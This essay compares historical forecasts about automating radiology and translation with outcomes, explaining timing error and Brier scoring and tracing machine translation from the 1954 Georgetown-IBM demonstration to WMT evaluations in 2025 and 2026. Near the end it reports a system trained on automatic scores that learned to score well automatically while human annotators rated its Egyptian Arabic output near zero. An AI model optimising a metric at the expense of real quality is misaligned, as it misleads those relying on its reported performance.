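# How forecasts about automating medicine, driving and translation compare with what happened

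## What a dated forecast about a task claims, and how to score it

Forecasts of automation are predictions that a machine will be able to do a human task by a certain date. Since the 1950s, researchers, company executives and panels of experts have predicted when computers would translate documents, diagnose patients, read X-rays and drive cars. More recently, they have predicted when artificial intelligence (AI) would have dangerous skills in biology and computer security. Governments, investors and students choosing a career act on these predictions. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened.

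Two people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether a forecast came true. This is usually because one takes the forecast to mean that a machine can do the work, and the other takes it to mean that a worker no longer does it.

### One radiologist's day

A task is one piece of work with an input and an output that somebody can check, such as reporting one chest X-ray. A job is the bundle of tasks, duties and legal responsibilities that an employer pays one person to take on. The two can differ greatly, as they do for radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. In the autumn of 2012, a trained observer followed 14 radiologists through their shifts at three Vancouver-area hospitals, for about 154 hours in all. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) reports the results.

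In an eight-hour day, the radiologist spends just under three hours (36.4%) reading images. Another three and a half hours (43.8%) go on supervising scans, carrying out procedures guided by images, teaching, meetings, advising other doctors and seeing patients. Protocols, the instructions for performing each requested scan, take about an hour (12.7%), and the remaining half hour or so is personal time. Colleagues interrupt six times an hour. A machine that read every image perfectly would do about three hours of the radiologist's work and leave about five hours of the day unchanged.

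Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, used a different method and put "perform and interpret the study" at 66.7% of a radiologist's time. He averaged the Vancouver figures with those from a study of a single trainee in brain imaging, and he counted procedures together with reading. Anyone who states what share of a job AI can do has made choices like these, often without mentioning them.

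Langlotz then estimated how much time each kind of AI tool would save and multiplied the effects to get a figure for the whole job. If software that advises doctors on which scans to order cuts orders by 3%, and software that drafts reports saves 20% of the time on the rest, then 0.97 × 0.80, or about 78%, of the original work remains. With every tool included, some based on his own judgement because no measurements existed, he projected 33% fewer hours within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. He still thought job losses were unlikely, because doctors keep ordering more scans. The number of scans would have to grow by about 49% to offset the 33% cut in hours. CT and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, or grew by about 41% every five years, so growth at that pace would fall a little short. But Langlotz says his projections probably lie at the upper end, since few hospitals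 will adopt every tool, so a large saving on tasks could still mean little or no loss of jobs.

### Five things a forecaster might mean

A forecast about a task can refer to any of five stages. An example is the forecast "machines will translate by 2030", compared with a hypothetical world at the end of that year.

| Stage | What has to happen | In the invented 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A machine does the task at least once, perhaps on inputs its makers chose | True: a program translates a speech live at a trade fair |
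| Test parity | A machine scores as well as human experts on a fixed test of the task | True for news articles from German into English |
| Unsupervised use | The machine does the task for real users, with no human checking each output or ready to take over at once | True for hotel reviews, false for contracts |
| Wide adoption | Most organisations that need the task done routinely use a machine for it | True: most agencies start from a machine's draft, which a translator corrects |
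| Job loss | Fewer people hold the job because machines do the task | False: there is more text to translate, and as many translators |

The forecaster can truthfully cite the trade fair, and a critic the translators. The stages also need not come in this order. In the invented 2030, most agencies use the machine before anyone trusts it to translate a contract unsupervised.

A forecaster can be right about one stage and wrong by decades about the next, because different obstacles stand between the stages. Mousa describes several of them in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Software that reads scans well on data from one hospital can perform as much as 20 percentage points worse on data from others. The US Food and Drug Administration asks the makers of a tool that assists a doctor to show only that it performs as well as products already on the market. The makers of a tool that works alone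 must also show that it will refuse scans outside its competence.

Adopting a technology may not lead to job loss, even when it saves a great deal of labour. Mousa writes that when Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year, and no radiologist lost a job. Americans' use of imaging rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists assumed that job loss would follow.

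### Early, late or impossible to settle

A resolution criterion is the stated condition for judging whether a forecast came true. The forecast "Machines will translate by 2030" has no such criterion. "By the end of 2030 a machine will score at least as high as the average of five professional translators on these 1,000 sentences" has most of one, but it leaves out who will mark the translations.

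Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a date means little until the forecaster has fixed the target, the measure of progress and the threshold, down to the version of the test. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, revised its test, and Costa compared the seven systems with results on both versions. Each doubling in task length on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, though with only seven systems the true figure could be anywhere from just over 2 to 2.6. A forecast that gives a threshold but not a version could therefore be right on one version and wrong on the other.

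Given a criterion, the simplest measure of accuracy is the timing error:

timing error = year achieved − year forecast

A positive timing error means the event came later than forecast (over-prediction), and a negative one means it came earlier (under-prediction). The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, according to Muehlhauser (2016), a history of AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, so Simon's timing error was +30 years.

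Some forecasts fit the formula badly. If someone promised a machine for 2020 and it has not arrived by December 2026, the forecast is an over-prediction, but we know only that its error is at least six years. If an expert called a task out of reach and a machine then did it, the forecast is an under-prediction with no numerical error. A forecast "by 2030" that comes true in 2026 is correct as worded, though the error of −4 is still worth recording. The length of the forecast also matters, since being three years late is a worse mistake on a five-year forecast than on a forty-year one. Each stage has its own timing error, so in the invented world above, a forecaster could be early on job loss and late on test parity with the same sentence.

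### Scoring a probability

Timing error takes no account of how sure the forecaster was. The usual remedy comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score based on squared errors. For a yes/no forecast it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and for a set of forecasts one takes the average. Brier himself added the squares for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. The version in University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* counts each event once and runs from 0 to 1.

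Suppose two forecasters answer ten questions of the form "Will a machine match human experts on this test by 2030?" The confident one says 95% every time and the cautious one says 60%. Each time the event happens, the confident forecaster scores 0.0025 and the cautious one 0.16. Each time it does not, they score 0.9025 and 0.36. If nine of the ten events happen, the confident forecaster has the better average, about 0.09 against 0.18. If six happen, the confident forecaster averages 0.36 and the cautious one 0.24. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is also better than the confident forecaster's 0.36.

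Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of the event is q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q. Brier wrote that forecasters who report only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them are "fooling nobody" but themselves.

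A score should also be compared with a baseline, because easy questions produce good scores. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts for a period in which it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's scale, where lower is better, and somebody who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Few long-range forecasting exercises allow such a comparison, according to Open Philanthropy's review *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*.

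A forecast can also score badly when most people would call it close. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an event that a forecaster thinks likely by 7 July and that happens on 14 July. The paper proposes deriving a probability for every date, so that a week's delay makes little difference to the score. This works only for forecasters who give probabilities, and Open Philanthropy found that older forecasts mostly used words like "possibly" and "likely", or gave no indication of likelihood. Reading a bare "by 1980" as 100% would be unfair to a forecaster who meant "probably". For most of the older claims, timing error is the best available measure.

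### How a track record can mislead

People repeat spectacular forecasting failures more often than cautious forecasts that turned out to be right. Writers also choose examples that suit their view. Open Philanthropy observed that authors who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient examples, while authors who think it hopeless list a few disasters. Larger collections can be lopsided too. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one widely used set of AI forecasts came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer contacted in 2011 and 2012.

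Some of the famous failures have also been exaggerated in later accounts. Writers often quote Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter made at least one other mistake, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Early researchers could still be over-optimistic, as the chess forecast shows, but these cases are a reason to check the original text before scoring a forecast.

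To avoid selection bias, a study can score a complete list of forecasts or use a survey, which records every answer. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed all 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in a 1967 book. Judges rated fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. The figure was about 80% in computers and communication, so quoting only that part of the list would have made Kahn and Wiener look much more accurate than they were. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two significantly affected accuracy. Forecasters did better with quantitative methods and over shorter periods. Open Philanthropy was not convinced by the study's model of random guessing, so the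 comparison between methods is safer to rely on than any claim that the forecasters beat chance.

Many forecasters also had a commercial interest in their forecasts. A founder who tells investors that the product is fifteen years away will probably raise less money than one who says three. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, examined two large surveys of experts about future technology, one German and one Austrian. The people who rated their own knowledge highest were the most optimistic, and among them those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. The bias is therefore not purely commercial, and Tichy attributed it to the experts' involvement in their fields and to their underestimating how hard it is to put an invention into practice and spread it. Those problems arise mainly in the later stages, which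 suggests discounting an insider's date for wide adoption more heavily than their date for a demonstration. Sceptics can also have an interest in the date, as when a professional body prefers late dates because its members stand to lose work.

Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. One 1964 forecast in Open Philanthropy's review was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled this in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another forecast from the same year was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. A vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict. Otherwise, it is fairer to report the verdict for each reading or leave the forecast unscored.

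Medicine, driving and translation are more useful test cases than most because each has decades of dated claims and outcomes that an outsider can observe: whether anyone is sitting in the driver's seat, whether a biopsy confirms the diagnosis, whether a bilingual reader accepts the text. Forecasts of machine intelligence in general have less definite outcomes. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked one group of researchers about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another about machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. But the three fields are famous partly for their broken promises, so a count of failures among them would exaggerate how often forecasters fail in general. The stage at which each forecast went wrong, and by how many years, is better evidence.

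## Translation, 1954 to 1966: promised within five years, then judged impossible

On 7 January 1954, IBM invited reporters and government officials to its New York headquarters to watch a computer translate Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed the sentences onto punched cards, and a printer produced the translations a few seconds later. In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, the historian Hutchins traces the project to Leon Dostert, a Georgetown University linguist. Dostert went to a 1952 conference on machine translation as a sceptic and came away convinced that the field needed a public demonstration.

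### Six rules and 250 words

The machine, an IBM 701, held a dictionary of 250 Russian words and six rules for choosing and ordering their English equivalents. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), reports more than sixty sentences, while Hutchins (1994), in *The Georgetown-IBM Demonstration, 7th January 1954*, counts 49. The Georgetown linguists chose the sentences carefully. Many were about chemistry and reused the same patterns with a few words changed, as in "They prepare TNT", "TNT is prepared out of coal" and "Ammonite is prepared out of saltpeter". There were no questions, negatives, past tenses or subordinate clauses. Before using the computer, the linguists tried their instructions on officials in Washington who knew no Russian but were able to work out the right English by hand.

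Each dictionary entry was a whole word, a stem or an ending, and carried numerical codes. One code selected a rule, and the others were marks the program checked when it applied a rule to a neighbouring entry. The program processed a sentence about geometry, *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*, as follows.

| Entry | English choices | What the program did | Result |
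|---|---|---|---|
| *vyelyichyina* | magnitude | Took the only choice | magnitude |
| *ugl-* | coal, or angle | Found code 222 on the next entry, so took the second choice | angle |
| *-a* | of, or nothing | Found no code 23 on the entry before, so took the first choice and reversed the order | of angle |
| *opryedyelyayetsya* | is determined | Took the only choice | is determined |
| *otnoshyenyi-* | relation, or the relation | Found code 25 on the ending of the next word, so took the second choice | the relation |
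| *-yem* | by, or nothing | Found no code 23, so took the first choice and reversed the order | by the relation |
| *dlyini*, *dugi* | length and arc, each with an ending meaning "of" | Treated the endings like *-a* above | of length, of arc |
| *k* | to, or for | Found code 221 on the next entry, so took the first choice | to |
| *radyiusu* | radius, with an ending meaning "to" or nothing | Found code 23 on *k*, so left the ending out | radius |

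The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." The program chose "angle" because of the ending of the Russian word *ugla*, regardless of what the rest of the sentence was about. *Uglya* would have given "coal", as Ubell (1954) explained in *It's all done by machine* in the New York Herald Tribune.

Hutchins thinks it is only partly fair to dismiss the demonstration as rigged, as people often have. The linguists could have produced new chemistry sentences by adding words to the existing patterns, so that part was a real but tiny prototype. The sentences on other subjects relied on dictionary entries that mostly served one sentence each, and nobody could have built a larger system that way.

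### Three forecasts for the late 1950s

The organisers made three separate forecasts that day, all with a range of three to five years, which means 1957 to 1959.

Cuthbert Hurd, IBM's director of applied science, made the forecast about hardware. He told the New York Times that IBM would design a computer specially for translation, and Plumb (1954) reported in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* that it should be ready in three to five years. By February 1964 the US Air Force had IBM translation equipment in full operation, processing about 100,000 Russian words a day, so Hurd was at most five years late.

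Dostert told Ubell that machines would read printed Russian directly, without punched cards, in "possibly three to five years". In the mid-1960s the Air Force still paid typists to key in every word, though this hardly mattered because getting the text into the machine accounted for only 11% of the cost.

Dostert also made the third forecast, that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He also said that nobody could yet put a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out. Kenny (1954) gave newspaper readers a stronger version in *Robot translates nimbly*, writing that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be translating all languages within a few years.

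Dostert's forecast is vague enough to cause the scoring problems described earlier. If rough translation between one pair of languages counts, the forecast came true about four years late, since Georgetown had systems working at two laboratories by 1963. But Dostert had said several languages, and in 1955 he claimed the experiment had shown that people did not need to edit the text before or after translation, except to polish the style. That amounts to a forecast of unsupervised use, which had not come true for any language by 1966. The demonstration had reached only the first stage, on inputs its makers chose.

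### "The box was in the pen"

The publicity helped bring in government money. The CIA began funding Georgetown's work in 1956, and Bar-Hillel (1960) cited an estimate that by 1958 American research on machine translation cost about $1.5 million a year and involved about 150 people.

MIT hired Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 as the world's first full-time researcher in machine translation, according to Schwartz, in *The History and Promise of Machine Translation*, and he later hosted the conference that won Dostert over. By 1960 he thought his colleagues were pursuing an unattainable goal. He gave his reasons in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), an appendix to his survey of the field.

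In Bar-Hillel's example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Suppose *pen* can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who reads English picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose the right meaning.

The usual view, which dated from a 1949 memorandum by the mathematician Warren Weaver, was that a program could determine a word's meaning by examining enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel objected that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. Here they need to know roughly how big things are to see that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen, and the paragraph about John doesn't give those sizes. The method that separated "angle" from "coal" doesn't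 help either, because "pen" has the same spelling and endings in both senses.

Colleagues generally answered that one could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this was hopeless, because it would require a "universal encyclopedia", and even that would not be enough. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and in 1960 nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the right inference at the right moment. Macklovitch (1995) adds that the pen example already requires this kind of reasoning, since knowing the sizes of the objects is useless without working out which can be inside the other.

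Bar-Hillel's practical conclusion was milder than his title. He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they occur sometimes, anyone who promises the quality of a good human translator has to employ a person to correct the output. He wanted researchers to accept this and build aids for translators. He also warned them not to be misled by fast early progress, because the last 20% of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent would always stay out of reach.

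### What the ALPAC committee compared

In 1964 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, the main sponsors of machine translation research, wanted advice on whether to keep funding it. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned. One of them, Oettinger (1963), had already agreed in print with the main points of Bar-Hillel's critique.

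ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) treated translation as a service the government buys, and compared machines with the people already supplying it. It found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Another 500 were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators.

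On cost and speed, the machines did badly:

| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine, with human correction | $36 | 109 days |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | no figure |
| Air Force outside contractors | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | about $22 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The comparison is biased in favour of the machine because the first two costs exclude overheads, while the contractors' price includes them. A faster computer would not have shortened the delays, which came from editing, production and queues between the steps.

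To measure quality, the psychologist John Carroll asked 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian to rate sentences from six translations of a Russian book on a scale from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear). The three human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and the three machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7, though some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones.

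Uncorrected machine output cost $7.63 per 1,000 words, $13.97 less than a translation from the Joint Publications Research Service. But people took twice as long to read it. At $10 an hour, the extra time cost 80 cents per reader, so eighteen readers were enough to cancel the saving. ALPAC assumed that most translations had 175 readers, because one agency routinely made 175 copies. That number seems high, especially as the committee worried elsewhere about translations that nobody reads.

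That left post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's draft. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project tried to produce usable translations and had to resort to post-editing. The corrected versions took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more. In its own small trial with 23 translators, ALPAC found that post-editing and ordinary translation both averaged 8.7 words a minute. The four fastest translators produced about a third less when post-editing, while the four slowest produced 37% more.

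ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text "and none is in immediate prospect", but it did not call the goal impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, though he called the date "anybody's guess". ALPAC recommended funding linguistics as a science and machine aids for human translators. The German armed forces already had one such aid, a computer that printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small trial, translators without a glossary took 66% longer on average.

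Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, argues that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and persuaded the public that the field was hopeless. Some of the decline came earlier, as Georgetown received no funding after 1963 and Harvard's project closed in 1964. Other projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor, but he faults the committee for considering only the US government's need for Russian and for comparing ordinary output from 1964 with the hand-picked sentences of 1954. He also thinks the committee's figure of $20 million for ten years of research was too high and that $12–13 million is closer.

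### Where the optimists and Bar-Hillel went wrong

Dostert told Ubell that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used six rules for 250 words, so he was expecting the vocabulary to grow eighty-fold and the rules only about seventeen-fold. That might have worked if new words had behaved like the old ones. But no word in the demonstration had more than two English equivalents, because the linguists had allowed only two. Words in real scientific articles had many more. One system of the mid-1960s coped by printing the alternatives and leaving the choice to the reader, so that a list of plants included "onion/bow". When IBM researchers counted the corrections that editors had made to four machine-translated articles, words with several meanings were the largest category in three of them. (A second study, which used different categories, put missing words first.)

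The optimists had therefore underestimated how much a translator has to know to choose between meanings, as Bar-Hillel correctly argued. But he wrongly assumed that people would have to write down all this knowledge, along with the rules for reasoning from it. Current systems are neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts words well, and in the process the network learns a good deal about which things fit inside which. When such a system translates the story of Little John into French, its internal representation of *pen* depends on all the words around it, and it will normally translate the word as *parc* (a playpen) rather than *stylo* (a writing pen).

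That sentence is now a poor test because Bar-Hillel made it famous, and it probably appears many times in the networks' training data. He predicted that any ad hoc fix would fail on the next example. Current models usually translate new examples of the same kind correctly too, though they still make mistakes, particularly with rare meanings or when the surrounding text is missing.

Bar-Hillel had come closer to the answer in 1953, when he wrote that accurate, fully automatic translation would require storage for trillions of bits, programming techniques that let machines learn, or some combination of the two (Bar-Hillel 1953). An ordinary laptop now stores several trillion bits, and today's translation systems work by learning. In his 1960 argument he did not consider learning at all, and Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach"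 that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. His forecast for "the foreseeable future" held for decades, but "never" was too pessimistic.

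## Translation since 2016: forecasts of human-level quality and the work of translators

In May and June 2016, a few months before Google switched its translation service to neural networks, a team led by Katja Grace asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. Three of the tasks involved translation, and 35 to 42 researchers answered the question for each. Unlike Dostert's 1954 forecasts, these had criteria, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the wording.

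| Task | Median forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Came true about on time |
| Translate speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films | 2026 | Probably feasible, but nobody seems to have tested it |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document | End of 2032 | Not yet due |

### Three criteria from 2016

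The fluent-amateur standard required a machine to translate about as well as a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", for most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. This is a forecast of test parity, with a lower standard than usual.

Researchers rarely compare machines with untrained bilinguals, but the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares them with professionals every year. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) placed the professional translations in the top group, which includes statistical ties, for seven of eleven language pairs. In the other four, at least one machine did better than the professionals. A machine that can compete with professionals is presumably as good as an amateur, so the forecast was about right. The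 date may even have been a year too late, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

The speech task was to translate a new language "given only unlimited films with subtitles in the new language". The system could also use any amount of ordinary training data for other languages. The criterion set no standard for the quality of the translation. The parts of such a system exist. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) learned to transcribe speech from 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts, which are much like subtitled films. In 2017 two research groups showed that a program could learn to translate between languages from separate texts in each, without any translated examples. Someone who combined these methods could probably handle a new language that resembled a well-documented one. But nobody appears to have run the experiment, so it is fairer to leave the forecast unscored.

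The hardest task was to translate a text in a newly discovered language into English "as well as a team of human ...". The only help would be one document in both languages, like the Rosetta Stone, that contained every word of the text.

The closest test uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave language models passages from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. They scored the results from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters matched a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. Tanzer, who had learned some Kalamang from the same materials, scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, translations into Kalamang by Google's Gemini 1.5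 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, were rated close to the human learner's, though its translations into English were clearly worse.

Unlike the Rosetta Stone, a grammar book explains the language, but this difference mattered less than one might expect. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) tested the parts of the book separately and found that almost all the benefit came from its translated example sentences. The models were therefore learning mainly from bilingual text, as the forecast requires. But matching one learner is a much lower standard than matching a team of experts, which no model has yet done.

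### Kurzweil's translating telephone

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a bolder forecast about speech in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He predicted that by 2009 an English speaker would be able to phone a friend in Japan who would hear the words in Japanese, and that this technology would be "commonly used for many language pairs".

In 2009 a start-up released Jibbigo, a phone app that translated short spoken phrases between English and Spanish, so Kurzweil would have been right if he had predicted only a demonstration. Skype began testing translated calls in December 2014. Samsung added translation of ordinary phone calls to its Galaxy S24 in January 2024, and Apple brought live translation to its AirPods earphones in 2025. Kurzweil's date was 15 years too early if "commonly used" means a standard feature on a popular phone, and more than 15 years too early if it means that people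 routinely make calls this way.

Live translation is harder than translating a document, because the system has to recognise the words, often over background noise, and start translating before the speaker has finished. A German speaker may leave the verb until the end of the sentence, so the system must either wait for it, which makes the conversation awkward, or predict it. Current products are good enough for directions, shopping and many routine meetings, but misrecognised names and numbers are still common errors.

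### The human parity dispute of 2018

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system could translate Chinese news into English as well as people do. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for machine and human translations.

The test consisted of 2,001 sentences that WMT had taken from news articles in 2017. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, without the rest of the article, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system and a new professional translation both averaged about 69, so Microsoft had achieved parity by its own definition.

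Microsoft published the translations, which let others check the result. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between the machine's version and the human one, showing them either single sentences or whole articles (*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, 2018).

| What the raters judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
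| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When raters judged the accuracy of single sentences, they had no statistically significant preference between the human and machine translations. When they read the whole article, they preferred the human translation. The machine had translated each sentence separately, so it could make mistakes that nobody would notice from one sentence alone. In one article, it gave the same phone service several English names, while the human translator used one name throughout.

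Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem, which was that about half of the Chinese sentences came from English articles that WMT had paid people to translate into Chinese. Translated text is easier to turn back into English because it tends to be simpler than original writing and to follow the structure of the language it came from. The study found no significant difference between Microsoft's system and the human translators on the translated sentences, but the human translators were significantly better on sentences that Chinese journalists had written. The gap was wider when professional translators did the rating than when other bilinguals did.

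Microsoft's result was genuine, but it was for translating unconnected sentences, half of which were already translations. Hardly anyone needs this done, because readers want whole articles, and in 2018 human translators still translated those better than machines did.

### Machines against professionals at WMT

WMT's organisers have since dealt with most of these objections. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation that used recent texts originally written in the source language, supplied whole documents and employed professional annotators. For most language pairs, each annotator marked the minor and major errors in a passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. The organisers also used software to pick out difficult texts, because translation systems had become too good at the easy ones.

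The annotators judged translations in 16 language pairs, 15 of which included a professional human translation. These are some of the average scores:

| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
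| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because each language pair had its own annotators. The human translation was best or tied for best in six of the 15 pairs, and at least one machine beat it in the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs.

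These professionals may not have been working at their best. Tom Kocmi, who led the study and considers claims of human parity unreliable, told the trade publication Slator that human translators get tired and work under time pressure, and that WMT did not allow them to start from a machine's draft. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that WMT's human translations are not checked the way a legal document or a published novel would be.

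In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) tested whether hurried annotators were missing machines' mistakes, as crowd workers had in 2018. They asked 13 professional linguists to re-examine English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 test. The linguists spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds for the original annotators, and found about seven times as many errors. Even so, the human translation had no clear lead. It and the best machine both averaged 83.9 out of 100. The linguists found the best machines more accurate than the human translator but less fluent. So, at least for English to Russian, the criticism that discredited Microsoft's 2018 claim is no longer enough to rule out human-level machine translation.

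Human translations also contain many errors. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined the WMT tests in which annotators had classified every error. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the human-translated passages had at least one error. The human translation ranked first in five of the six pairs from 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three from 2024.

By 2026, WMT no longer used translations written from scratch as its standard of comparison. WMT (2026) says that any reference translations for that year's test will be machine output that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used an AI judge to rank the 2026 entries. Machine drafts corrected by people had an average rank of 1.3 in the six language pairs that included them. Human translations from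 scratch averaged 13.3 in seven pairs, behind most of the leading AI models. The judge was a fairly old model, GPT-4.1 mini, and may favor translations that stay close to the original sentence structure, as corrected drafts do. But the result suggests that people can improve a good machine draft even when they can't produce a better translation from scratch.

### Where machines still fail

Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, had the worst results in 2025. Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100, and many systems produced Swahili instead. The human translation scored only 9.6, and the four annotators rarely agreed, so the scores are weak evidence of whether machines or people translate Maasai better. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers across the Arab world.

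Automatic scoring did not detect this mistake. One Chinese system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100. Its developers had used similar automatic scores to train it, so it had learned to produce translations that got high automatic scores.

This makes it hard to tell how far the newest models have caught up in smaller languages. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) tested models on 64 languages with relatively little online text, paired with Chinese or English. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 94 out of 100, almost the same as in major languages. But AI models did the scoring, and a model that is weak in a language is also weak at judging translations in it. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *North Small Translate*, where they trained a system with an AI judge and its translations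 got worse in several smaller languages. Human raters can reach different conclusions. In *Ibom NLP* (2025), a study of Nigerian minority languages, most raters preferred a small specialised model to Gemini 2.5 Flash for translating Anaang and Efik into English, by more than 20 points, but they slightly preferred Gemini for Ibibio. The study used only 50 test examples, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model.

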